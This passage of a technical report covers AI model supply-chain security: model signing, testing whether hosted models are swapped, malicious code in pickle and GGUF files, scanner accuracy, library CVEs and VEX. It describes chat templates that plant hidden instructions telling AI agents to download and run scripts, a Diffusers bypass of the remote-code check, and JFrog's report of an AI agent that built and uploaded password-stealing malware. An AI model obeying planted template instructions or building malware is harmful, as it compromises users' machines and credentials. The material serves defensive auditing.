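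5. The tool records the signature in a public log to which Sigstore can add entries but from which it can't remove them. It receives proof that the entry is there.
6. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof alongside the model.

To check a model, the user tells the verification tool which identity to expect and which provider should have confirmed it. The tool checks the certificate, the signature and the proof from the log, then hashes the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. The user needs to name the expected identity because an attacker can produce a valid signature under their own name. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, gives the exact email address to require for its Granite models.

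*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking the model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. A check at download alone would miss a file that someone later replaced on the company's own server.

The public log is meant to expose misuse of an identity. If a thief or a dishonest employee signs a model in a company's name, the log shows an entry that the company did not intend. This helps only if the company watches the log. Meiklejohn and colleagues think technology can't prevent many of these attacks, and aim to make them detectable.

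They also measured how long signing takes. On a powerful server, hashing and signing the 30 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B took about a second and a half. The largest model they tried, at almost 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it for hashing. Verification requires the same hashing plus about six milliseconds, and it works offline. Models of the size that the example company runs can therefore be checked without much delay.

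### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can see a "Signed" badge and verify the files with an open-source tool. Users who follow the instructions download the certificate from the same catalogue site as the models. An attacker who controlled the site could in principle replace both the model files and the certificate, so a cautious team would save the certificate once and use that copy for later checks. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but still calls the feature experimental.

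Google's security team and Kaggle, Google's model hub, prototyped a way to sign models for publishers who would never sign by themselves. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the process. Publishers upload as usual, and the hub signs each model with the identity of the publisher's account, then checks the signature and displays the result. Nearly every model on a hub that adopted this would be signed, but the signatures would be only as reliable as the accounts. Someone with a stolen password could upload a bad model and receive a valid signature for it. A hub that lets people reuse deleted account names would also have to stop the new owner of a name from signing as the old one.

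Signing still seems rare on Hugging Face. The measurements behind the 2% figure, which include *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), predate the OMS format. The page for *modelvet*, a small checking tool, calls OMS signatures "essentially unadopted" on the hub but gives no count. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face. The purchase could make signing more common on Hugging Face, the largest hub, because Nvidia already signs its own catalogue.

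Signatures also help only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking is still a manual step for models downloaded onto servers. Red Hat ships a tool that automates it. When an administrator marks a group of containers, the tool verifies the model's signature before the main program starts. A team could get the same effect by adding the verification command to its start-up script and having the script stop if verification fails.

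### What a signature does not show

A valid signature shows that a particular identity signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. It gives no information about how the model behaves or how the publisher made it, as Meiklejohn and colleagues point out. A publisher can sign a biased model, or one with a hidden flaw, as easily as a good one. CoSAI suggests that publishers also sign statements about a model, such as its training data or its score on a test. The signature then proves who made the statement, and users can stop trusting a publisher whose statements turn out to be false. (Publishers can sign bills of materials in the same way.)

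Some signatures cover only part of a model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights but leave out templates and other small files, which people often edit afterwards. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour through a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it when the model runs prevents the paper's attack, but the paper says this is rare on open hubs. The auditor should check the files in the model's folder against the signed manifest and investigate any that the manifest doesn't list.

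Even if the laboratory had signed its original drafting model, that signature couldn't verify the copy the example company runs, because a third party quantized the copy and its bytes are entirely different. The third party could sign the copy, but that would prove only who made it, and a dishonest maker could sign an altered model.

To check a quantized file independently, someone would have to repeat the quantization and get the same file. This is often possible for ordinary software: independent testers can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, byte for byte. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked for everything needed to recreate one file from each of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None of the 198 repositories that contained a usable file had a complete record.

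Part of that result follows from the GGUF format, which has no field for the computer setup that produced the file. The files can still sometimes be recreated. Liu and Tsai tried with eight files from four repositories. Using only the model cards, they failed to reproduce any of the files in the most popular 4-bit format. They then supplied two missing details: a compiler setting that affects how the computer rounds numbers and, for some models, the precision the maker had chosen for each part. With these, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five on another.

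So the gap is largely in record-keeping, at least for recent files. If makers published those details, along with any calibration file they used and its hash, others could check their work. The file itself is necessary because Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one and did not get a match. They also found that one compiler setting made the output identical on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality, but the standard quantization software does not use it by default. Until makers change their habits, the company's best option is to make its own quantized copy from the laboratory's original. It can then verify the original's signature, if there is one, and record how it made the copy.

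### Hosted models

A team identifies a hosted model by the name it sends to the provider, because it has no files to hash or signature to check. That name can be a dated snapshot, which refers to one version of the model, or an alias, which refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI moved the alias `gpt-4o` from the model's May snapshot to `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Programs that used the alias began to receive answers from a different version without any change to their code.

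A dated snapshot is the nearest equivalent to a revision pin, so the inventory should list the snapshot's name instead of the alias. If the provider's responses include the name of the model that answered, the program should log it, because it may reveal a change that doesn't appear in the request.

However, providers eventually retire old snapshots, usually after giving notice, and requests for a retired snapshot then fail. Unless a team has its own copy of an open-weight model, which it can keep using for years, it has to switch when the provider decides. The inventory should include any announced retirement date so that the team has time to test a replacement.

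Even while a snapshot is available, the team has to trust that the provider is serving it. The provider could save money by running a more heavily quantized version, or change the software around the model in ways that affect its answers. A test for such changes has to compare many answers, because most hosted models generate text partly at random and may answer the same question differently.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts many times to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. One measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, combines these:

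MMD² = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. The trusted copy says "yes" half the time, and the provider's model says it 80% of the time. Average similarity is 0.50 within the first set, 0.68 within the second, and 0.50 between them, which gives 0.50 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If both models said "yes" equally often, the result would be zero. With samples, chance produces small differences, so the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates. If the original result is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the models probably differ.

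With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model about 77% of the time. The researchers then applied it to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. The test can't identify the reason, which could be quantization, different settings or a software mistake, so a failure doesn't prove dishonesty. The services may also have changed in the more than two years since.

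This works because anyone can download Llama and run a trusted copy. For a model that exists only on the provider's computers, the team has no independent copy to compare with. It can instead save the model's answers to a set of prompts when it first approves the model, then run the same prompts again each month. A significant difference would show that something has changed since the approval. If there is none, the service is probably behaving as it did then, but the team still has to trust the provider about which model that was.

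## Checking model files for code that runs on loading

A team can inspect the files of a downloaded model, unlike those of a hosted one. The team should do this before opening them, because some kinds of model file can contain code that runs when the file is opened. That code can use any passwords, files and network connections available to the person or server that opened the file. This check is separate from testing how the model behaves, since a model whose files contain no such code can still give harmful answers.

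### Why opening a pickle file can run a program

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to files. Many machine-learning libraries adopted it for models because it can store almost any Python object. A pickle file consists of instructions that the loader carries out to rebuild the saved object, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*.

Most of the instructions do routine work, such as creating a number or a list. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort the risky ones into three kinds:

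| Instruction | Normal use in a model | Use in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Fetches the function that rebuilds an array of weights | Fetches a function that runs operating-system commands |
| Invoke | Calls that function with the array's details | Calls it with the attacker's command |
| Alter | Fills in the settings of a rebuilt layer | Changes a setting elsewhere in the running program |

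These instructions are part of the format, so an attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in Python. The command runs while the file is loading, before the user uses the model.

Pickle seems to be less common in new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues used a similar download threshold but looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories. Yasmin and colleagues found that older models stay in use, so auditors will keep encountering pickle files for some time.

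### What safetensors leaves uncovered

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, number format, dimensions and position of each array of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader only copies numbers into memory.

The safetensors format protects the user only from code hidden in the weights file, not from code elsewhere in the repository. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle file beside the new one, and a program may still load the old one. In the Transformers library, the option `use_safetensors=True` explicitly selects the safetensors file.

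A repository can also contain scripts, and the format of the weights doesn't protect anyone who runs them. In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (May 2026), the security company HiddenLayer describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its model card almost word for word. It included a script, `loader.py`, that downloaded and ran data-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone probably inflated the numbers.

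### Program files in the repository

Some models need program files to work. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new way of representing word order. The weights are useless without the Python code that applies them, which each user would otherwise have to write by hand, so publishers put the code in the repository. If the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, the Transformers library downloads this code and runs it with the user's full privileges.

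Siddiq and colleagues studied about 45,000 repositories, across five hubs, with code that runs when a model is loaded. Hugging Face alone held about 2.1 million models at the time, which suggests that most models don't need such code. A team can often avoid it by choosing another model or by upgrading to a version of the library that supports the model's design directly.

An auditor can find these repositories as the study did, by searching for the tag `custom_code`, files named `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`, and Python files whose names begin with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`. Many repositories also contain scripts that never run during loading. The researchers excluded these by starting from the files that the library opens first and tracing which other code those files could reach. An auditor reading the code by hand can save time in the same way.

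Siddiq and colleagues ran three code analysers on the files, along with a tool that looks for known malicious patterns. Code analysers also report poor practice, such as an outdated encryption function, so a warning from one does not show that the publisher meant harm. The researchers found that people widely relied on unsafe defaults, that hubs differed in what they enforced, and that developers were confused about what running remote code involves. The finding about confusion comes from more than 600 online discussions, where people are more likely to post if they have a problem.

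Remote code can be harmful even when the original publisher is honest. An attacker can copy a good model, change its code and upload the result as an improved version. They can also take over the publisher's account or tamper with a copy stored on a company's own server. Revision pins and recorded hashes guard against later changes, but they only help if someone has read the code first.

### Chat templates and spare space in GGUF files

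The drafting model in the example project is a GGUF file. GGUF holds data in a fixed layout, so loading the weights does not run instructions from the file. But the file usually contains the chat template, which is written in the programming language Jinja.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that programs such as llama.cpp run the template in a restricted environment, where the usual tricks for reaching the operating system don't work. The template can still add text that the user never sees. This text might tell the model to begin each answer with a command for the user to copy, or tell an AI agent to download and run a script. In both cases the harmful program runs later, when the user or the agent follows the instruction.

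Switching to safetensors does not remove this risk. Düzgün notes that models in that format also have chat templates, in files such as `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`.

GGUF files can also hide whole programs. The header shows where the last array of weights ends, and loaders ignore anything after that point, so an attacker can put a program there without affecting the model. The program can't start by itself, but a command that the template shows the user can extract and run it. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end.

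Both problems are easy to check for. The auditor can print the template and compare it with the one in the laboratory's original repository. People sometimes edit templates for good reasons, such as correcting a mistake, so the team needs to read any differences before rejecting the file. The auditor can find extra data by comparing the file's size with the size its header implies. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does both checks without running the model and can rebuild the file without the extra data. Rebuilding keeps the weights the same but changes the file's hash, so the team has to record the new one.

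### Scanners that check names against a list

A scanner can read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and list the functions the file would import. The simplest scanners compare their names with a fixed list.

ModelScan, a free tool from Protect AI, mainly uses a list of forbidden functions. It raises fairly few false alarms, but it can miss a dangerous function that isn't on the list. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses a list of allowed functions and flags everything else. Its default list covers only a few basic Python types, so it flags almost all real models, which also import functions from libraries such as PyTorch. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both kinds of list.

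PyTorch's `weights_only` setting also uses a list of allowed functions, but it works during loading. If the file refers to any other function, loading stops. The setting has been on by default since PyTorch 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a file that this setting would block. Some libraries, including the text-analysis library Flair, switch the setting off so that their own models will load. Their users can lose the protection without changing the setting themselves.

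Function names alone can't separate safe model files from malicious ones because the same function can appear in both. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches an object's attribute by name. Attackers can use it to reach dangerous functions, but many image-recognition models in the YOLO family use it to rebuild their layers. When Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, all three flagged a harmless YOLO model because it used `getattr`.

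### Tools that look at what a file does

PickleBall makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find what kinds of object its models contain and which functions rebuild them. When someone loads a model from that library, PickleBall permits only those functions. The Flair model, which PyTorch's setting blocks, can then load without manual review. Loading takes about 2.6% longer. PickleBall still blocked 51 of the 252 harmless models in its test, and Qin and colleagues point out that it failed on 36 of the 51 YOLO models.

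DITTO, which Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, examines how the file uses each function:

1. The normal library opens the file and finds the pickle instructions, but DITTO intercepts them before they run.
2. DITTO simulates the instructions. When one would import or call a function outside PyTorch's allowed list, it records the step without carrying it out.
3. It removes the routine steps from the record, keeping those that involve a possibly risky function. In one malicious file, this cut 258 steps to two.
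4. A language model reads what remains and judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model.

The language model correctly identified `getattr` in the YOLO model as fetching an ordinary part of a layer. A scan takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the simpler scanners.

DITTO's accuracy depends on the language model it uses. With its default, a DeepSeek model, it caught all the malicious files in the test. With GPT-4.1-nano, an older and smaller model, it missed 24 of the 92, most of them harmless demonstrations that only print a message. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In seven of the 20 false alarms across three runs with the default model, DITTO's explanation described the file as harmless, so the explanation is worth reading as well as the verdict.

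A scanner can also run the file in isolation and monitor its behavior. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, by Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (June 2026), introduced a design called MOAT. MOAT loads the model in a controlled environment and records every request to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a network. It then compares these requests with a list of those normally made during loading. Models made with the same framework behave much alike, so each list needs only 4 to 21 entries. The approach works with formats other than pickle and can monitor a model during use as well as loading.

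Here is how the tools performed on sets of pickle files that researchers had already labelled:

| Tool | What it relies on | Clean and malicious files | Malicious files caught | Clean files flagged or blocked | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 959 and 92 | 91.6% | 4.9% | Qin and colleagues |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 959 and 92 | 100% | 28.7% | Qin and colleagues |
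| Fickling | Allowed functions | 959 and 92 | 98.8% | 99.5% | Qin and colleagues |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | Allowed functions | 254 and 80 | 100% | 37.8% | Digregorio and colleagues |
| PickleBall | Policy for each library | 252 and 84 | 100% | 20.2% | Kellas and colleagues |
| DITTO | How the file uses each function | 959 and 92 | 100% | 0.7% | Qin and colleagues |
| MOAT | Behaviour in isolation | 254 and 80 | 73.8% | 0% | Digregorio and colleagues |

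The rates for the first three tools leave out files they couldn't scan. This matters most for ModelScan, which scanned only 833 of the 1,051 files. Fickling did much better in the MOAT comparison, where it flagged 37.8% of clean files. That comparison included a Fickling mode designed for machine-learning models, so the mode a team chooses may greatly affect the results.

MOAT's 73.8% reflects a disagreement about what counts as malicious. It missed 21 files, 18 of which only print a message or do something similar. Its developers consider all 21 harmless to the computer, and by their labels MOAT caught every malicious file with no false alarms. A cautious team would still reject a model that prints a message when it loads, because the publisher has added code that doesn't belong in a model file.

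The tests also share many files because both later studies reused the collection that Kellas and colleagues had assembled, so they don't independently confirm each other. The number of malicious files is small too. A scanner that caught all 92 could still miss about 3% of similar files in the long run, and new attacks may not be similar. An attacker who knows how a scanner works may be able to build a file that passes it, so a clean result lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

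Digregorio and colleagues also ran MOAT on 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. This is good evidence that MOAT raises few false alarms on ordinary models, but it doesn't show how many malicious files MOAT missed, because nobody inspected the other 77,951. The researchers also left out the roughly 12% of collected files that needed extra libraries to run. In a separate test, MOAT caught all 31 sample attacks on PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow, including some that act only when the model is in use.

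Most teams can avoid relying on these tools by choosing a safetensors copy from the original publisher. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the team can try loading it with `weights_only` on. If that fails, the team can open the file once on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network access, save the weights as safetensors, and use the new file from then on.

### Frameworks that promise safe loading

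The developers of Keras and Skops promise that their libraries can load a complete model safely. Skops is a library from Hugging Face for sharing models made with scikit-learn, a common tool for simpler kinds of machine learning. In the same paper as their survey of practitioners, Digregorio and colleagues tested these promises and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each library. Each flaw let a model file run code of the attacker's choice during loading.

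Keras and Skops both avoid pickle by describing the model in JSON, a plain text format for data. But the library has to turn that description back into working code, for instance by finding the function that a layer's name refers to, so loading is only as safe as the checks during that step. In some cases the checks were too weak, and in others they didn't apply. Keras's safe mode had no effect on files in the older `.h5` format and didn't warn users about this. Skops could silently switch to a pickle-based loader when creating a model card.

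The developers have fixed all six flaws, most recently in Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0. Teams that use older versions lack some of the fixes, even if they have switched on every safety setting.

Formats that limit what a model file can express are easier to secure. ONNX, which works across frameworks, represents models using a limited set of predefined operations. Scikit-learn's documentation calls it the "most secure solution" for saving models. But many scikit-learn models can't be converted to ONNX, and the format is much less suitable for further training.

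### The scans that Hugging Face runs

Hugging Face was the only one of five major hubs with documented scanning when Digregorio and colleagues compared them. It runs these scans on uploaded files:

- ClamAV, a general antivirus program, looks for known malware.
- PickleScan lists the functions that a pickle file would import and marks suspicious ones.
- A secret scanner looks for passwords and access keys that publishers have uploaded by mistake.
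- Scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog look for threats specific to models.
- VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, joined the list in October 2025.

The site shows the most severe result as the final label, so one good scanner can make up for the others, but one false alarm is also enough to mark a file "Unsafe". The researchers uploaded a file for each of their six attacks, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled three files "Unsafe" and the two Skops files "Safe". The sixth never got a final label because a scanner didn't finish. The site also labelled two harmless Keras files that contained a custom layer "Unsafe".

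Qin and colleagues collected the site's labels for 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories. About two-thirds were "safe", a third were "caution", and 21 files were "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that use `getattr`. Another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result.

An "unsafe" label doesn't always stop people from downloading a file. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository whose pickle files ran commands and contacted outside servers when loaded. Hugging Face had flagged the repository, but it was still publicly available when Ali reported it. A team that wants to block flagged models must do so itself, for example in its internal copy of the hub. It should also check the individual scan results behind a "Safe" label, since the label can mean that no scanner supported the format.

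### Five malicious models among 226,310

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these contained GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Fewer people may have been affected, because one person can download a model several times.

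Two of the models, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows program hidden after the weights. The program gives an outsider remote control of the computer. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the templates were harmless until 26 November, when the account changed them to make the model start each answer with a command that unpacks and runs the program. Before that date, checking only the template would have missed the program, but a check for extra data would have caught both files. The other three models, from an account called timdedid, had templates with instructions for AI agents to download and run a script when the user's message contains a common phrase.

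Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but copies remain on the computers of people who had already downloaded them. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) also found one of the files on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. The reporters identified it from its SHA-256 hash without downloading the model. A company that records the hash of every model file can search its own inventory in the same way.

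Malicious files this rare are hard to find without many false alarms. Suppose a scanner catches all five models and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean repositories. It would flag about 226 clean ones:

0.001 × (226,310 − 5) ≈ 226

Only 5 of its 231 alerts, or about 2%, would be real. The same problem affects pickle files. If DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% held for the 77,974 files in the MOAT study, it would flag about 546 clean files alongside the 23 malicious ones. The number of false alarms might be lower, because Qin and colleagues included files that are particularly hard to judge, such as the 21 that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled.

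These numbers matter most to a hub, which has to deal with every alert. A company that uses three models will seldom see a false alarm and can set aside a flagged file while someone investigates. The risk also varies with the source. All five malicious models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the original model's restrictions, and came from accounts with no connection to the laboratory that made the original. A flagged file like that deserves more suspicion than one from a well-known publisher.

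### A repository with three ways to run code

Two days before the Malspark scan, the security company JFrog reported a fake Llama model on Hugging Face that contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings. The repository combined remote code, pickle files and a chat template, and the usual default settings block each of them:

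| Route | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| Python files that the model's configuration tells the library to run | Leaving `trust_remote_code` off |
| Two pickle files | PyTorch 2.6 or later, with `weights_only` on |
| A chat template that tries to reach the operating system | The restricted environment in which Transformers runs templates |

Some servers run templates without such a restricted environment, so a team that uses different software has to check how it handles them.

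JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the program published the agent's access key and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model, which contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The second model had no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine, so an auditor would have had to notice the missing weights or read the Python code.

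Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The program sent what it stole to a repository on Hugging Face, which a company's firewall probably allows if its servers download models from there. ThreatRoundup recommends letting those servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads. That rule would have stopped the program from sending out stolen passwords this way, even if someone had turned on remote code and loaded the model.

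## Checking libraries and models against known vulnerabilities

A scan of a model file looks for harmful code in the file itself, while a vulnerability check looks up published advisories. The lookup works well for most libraries in an AI project. An auditor can run the same lookup for a model, but will find hardly any advisories.

### Scanning the libraries

Pip-audit can check the 60 or so Python packages in the example project from a requirements file or in the environment where the program runs. Scanning the environment is usually better for AI projects because people often install packages that they never add to the file. Even then, a scan can miss several things:

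| Component | Why a scan can miss it | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| GPU libraries bundled inside a Python package | The advisory names the chip maker's library, not the Python package | Find the bundled version and check the chip maker's security bulletins |
| A GPU build from outside PyPI, with a version such as `2.6.0+cu124` | PyPI has no record of that exact version, so pip-audit can skip it | Read the list of skipped packages, or use the `--strict` option, which makes the audit fail instead |
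| Packages that someone installed from a notebook, an interactive document for running code in pieces | The notebook may have its own environment | Scan that environment too |
| Packages installed from source code | Different states of the code can have the same version number | Record the commit and check whether it includes the fix for each flaw |
| An inference server, the program that keeps a model in memory and answers requests | It often runs in a separate container | Scan that container too |

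If a compiled program such as llama.cpp runs the drafting model, pip-audit won't list it because it isn't a Python package. The team has to check its version separately.

Researchers also freeze old versions so they can repeat an experiment exactly. A scan reports known flaws in those versions, but upgrading to fix them could change the results. One solution is to keep the frozen environment for research, without access to passwords or customer data, and build the product with newer versions.

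### Vulnerable packages in language-model repositories

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source language models. Of the 33 that listed their required packages in a standard file, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. The Transformers library had the worst result, with 18 of the 22 version requirements for it including a vulnerable version.

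Exact version requirements were vulnerable in 19.8% of cases, and looser ones, such as "this version or newer", in 28.5%. The paper concludes that loose requirements carry more risk, but its method doesn't support this well. The paper counted a range as vulnerable if any version in it had a flaw, whereas an installer normally chooses the newest version that fits. A project with a loose requirement may therefore receive a patched version, while an exact requirement keeps the project on the old version until someone changes the requirement.

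Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted a code change that dealt with a vulnerability. When maintainers updated a package to fix a vulnerability, half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release. The researchers found these changes by searching for words such as "security" and "CVE", so they would have missed routine upgrades that happened to remove a flaw.

The median flaw was disclosed 56.2 months after the first release that contained it, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 632 of the 890 flaws, so this median may not represent AI libraries in general. Still, a clean scan shows only that nobody has published a flaw in the scanned versions yet.

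The study didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws in these repositories. They are mostly research code, created in 2021 on average, and a company's product could be more secure. But people copy public code, including its version requirements. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) traced the flaws in popular machine-learning repositories to 227 dependencies, and the repository with the most flaws was a collection of Python tutorials.

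AI coding agents can also install vulnerable package versions when a project requires them. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested agents on projects that required known-vulnerable versions of ten common packages. The agents installed them, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaws. It did so only after installing the packages, in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and 15 of 30 with Copilot. A team that lets agents set up its projects therefore still needs an automatic vulnerability scan.

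### Library flaws that a malicious model can trigger

A flaw in a library can make an otherwise blocked model dangerous. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw of this kind in June. The following month, the security company Zafran published details of several more in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models that is downloaded about seven million times a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) explains how they worked.

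Diffusers is supposed to refuse a repository's program files unless the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. But it checked for such files at one point and loaded them at another, so an attacker could get code past the check in several ways:

- CVE-2026-44827 involved an optional setting for the name of a program file. If the user left it empty, the library turned Python's empty value, `None`, into the file name `None.py`. The check overlooked a file with that name, but the loader ran it.
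- CVE-2026-45804 involved timing. The library requested the model's configuration twice, about 0.3 seconds apart, and checked only the first copy. An attacker who changed the configuration between the two requests could have new code run.
- CVE-2026-44513 covered three further variants. One bypassed the check when the user loaded a model from a local copy.

Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released a fixed version, 0.38.0, on 1 May. The CVEs appeared the same month. Before then, a package scan had no advisory to match, but an auditor who read a repository's files could have noticed `None.py`. The timing attack would have been much harder to spot because the attacker could restore the normal configuration moments later. Upgrading the library stops both attacks, whichever models the team uses. Pinning the full revision should also stop the timing attack,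 since the configuration at a given commit can't change.

### A hijacked package

In December 2024, attackers published malicious releases of Ultralytics, the library that runs YOLO models, on PyPI. Nguyen and colleagues describe how the attackers altered the files that download and load models so that a cryptocurrency miner ran before the model loaded.

Pip-audit would not have caught the first installations because nobody had yet written an advisory. Checking the model file would not have helped, since the malicious code was in the library. A team whose lock file pinned an older release and its hash would have been safe as long as it didn't upgrade during the attack. Once an advisory listed the bad releases, a scan could show other teams whether they had installed one.

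Some companies wait several days before accepting new releases, which gives others time to notice an attack. The delay also postpones security fixes, so they need a way to make exceptions for urgent ones.

### The change at the US National Vulnerability Database

Scanners can also miss published flaws because NIST now adds product lists only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria. The first criterion covers flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, according to MeriTalk (2026). NIST's notice also refers to a definition of critical software.

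NIST made the change although it had added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year before. It moved its backlog of CVEs published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE had already provided one. Anyone can email NIST to request details on a particular CVE, and it will add them as resources allow.

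For an AI project, the change probably matters most for the compiled programs that pip-audit doesn't cover. Scanners often have to use the database's product list to identify an inference server or a GPU library, whereas advisories for Python packages name the package directly. A specialised AI tool may also be too obscure to meet the priority criteria. The team should therefore follow the security announcements for the few such programs it uses.

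NIST says the new system is meant to stabilise the database while the agency develops more automation. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise it, Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*.

### Recording that a flaw does not apply

A scan can also report flaws that don't affect the product. Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a machine-readable way to record whether a flaw affects a product. A VEX statement names a product and a vulnerability and gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

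Suppose another package had brought an old version of Diffusers into the support assistant, but the assistant never used it to load a model. The company could publish this statement:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Product | Support assistant, build 212 |
| Vulnerability | CVE-2026-44827 |
| Status | Not affected |
| Justification | The program never runs the vulnerable code |

A customer who scans the company's SBOM would still find the old version of Diffusers, but a scanner that reads VEX files, such as Grype, can use the VEX statement to filter out the finding automatically. The customer has to trust the company's analysis, and the company would need to issue a new statement if a later build started using Diffusers.

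At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that engineers can spend longer deciding whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it. Reviewers made no changes to about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed. When a library has a version that fixes the flaw, upgrading is therefore often better than trying to show that the flaw doesn't matter, and VEX is most useful when the upgrade has to wait.

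### What counts as a vulnerability in a model

Before a model can appear in an advisory, someone has to decide that it has a vulnerability. The CVE Program authorises several hundred organisations, including software companies, to assign CVE numbers. These organisations follow the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August.

The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They don't mention model weights, but they forbid an organisation from accepting or refusing a case solely because the technology is AI. They also recommend assigning a number even if no fix exists or the organisation can't reach a clear decision.

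Applied to models, the rules seem to lead to these results:

| Problem | Would it qualify for a CVE? |
|---|---|
| A library runs a model's code despite a safety check | Yes, for the library |
| Someone uploads a model built as general-purpose malware | No, because the rules exclude deliberately malicious code |
| An attacker alters a legitimate model to make it malicious | Possibly, because the rules allow numbers for products modified in this way |
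| A publisher releases weights with a hidden trigger from poisoned training data | Possibly, if the trigger has a security impact |
| A user talks a model out of its restrictions | Unclear, because bypassing an "inherently imperfect" defence usually doesn't count |
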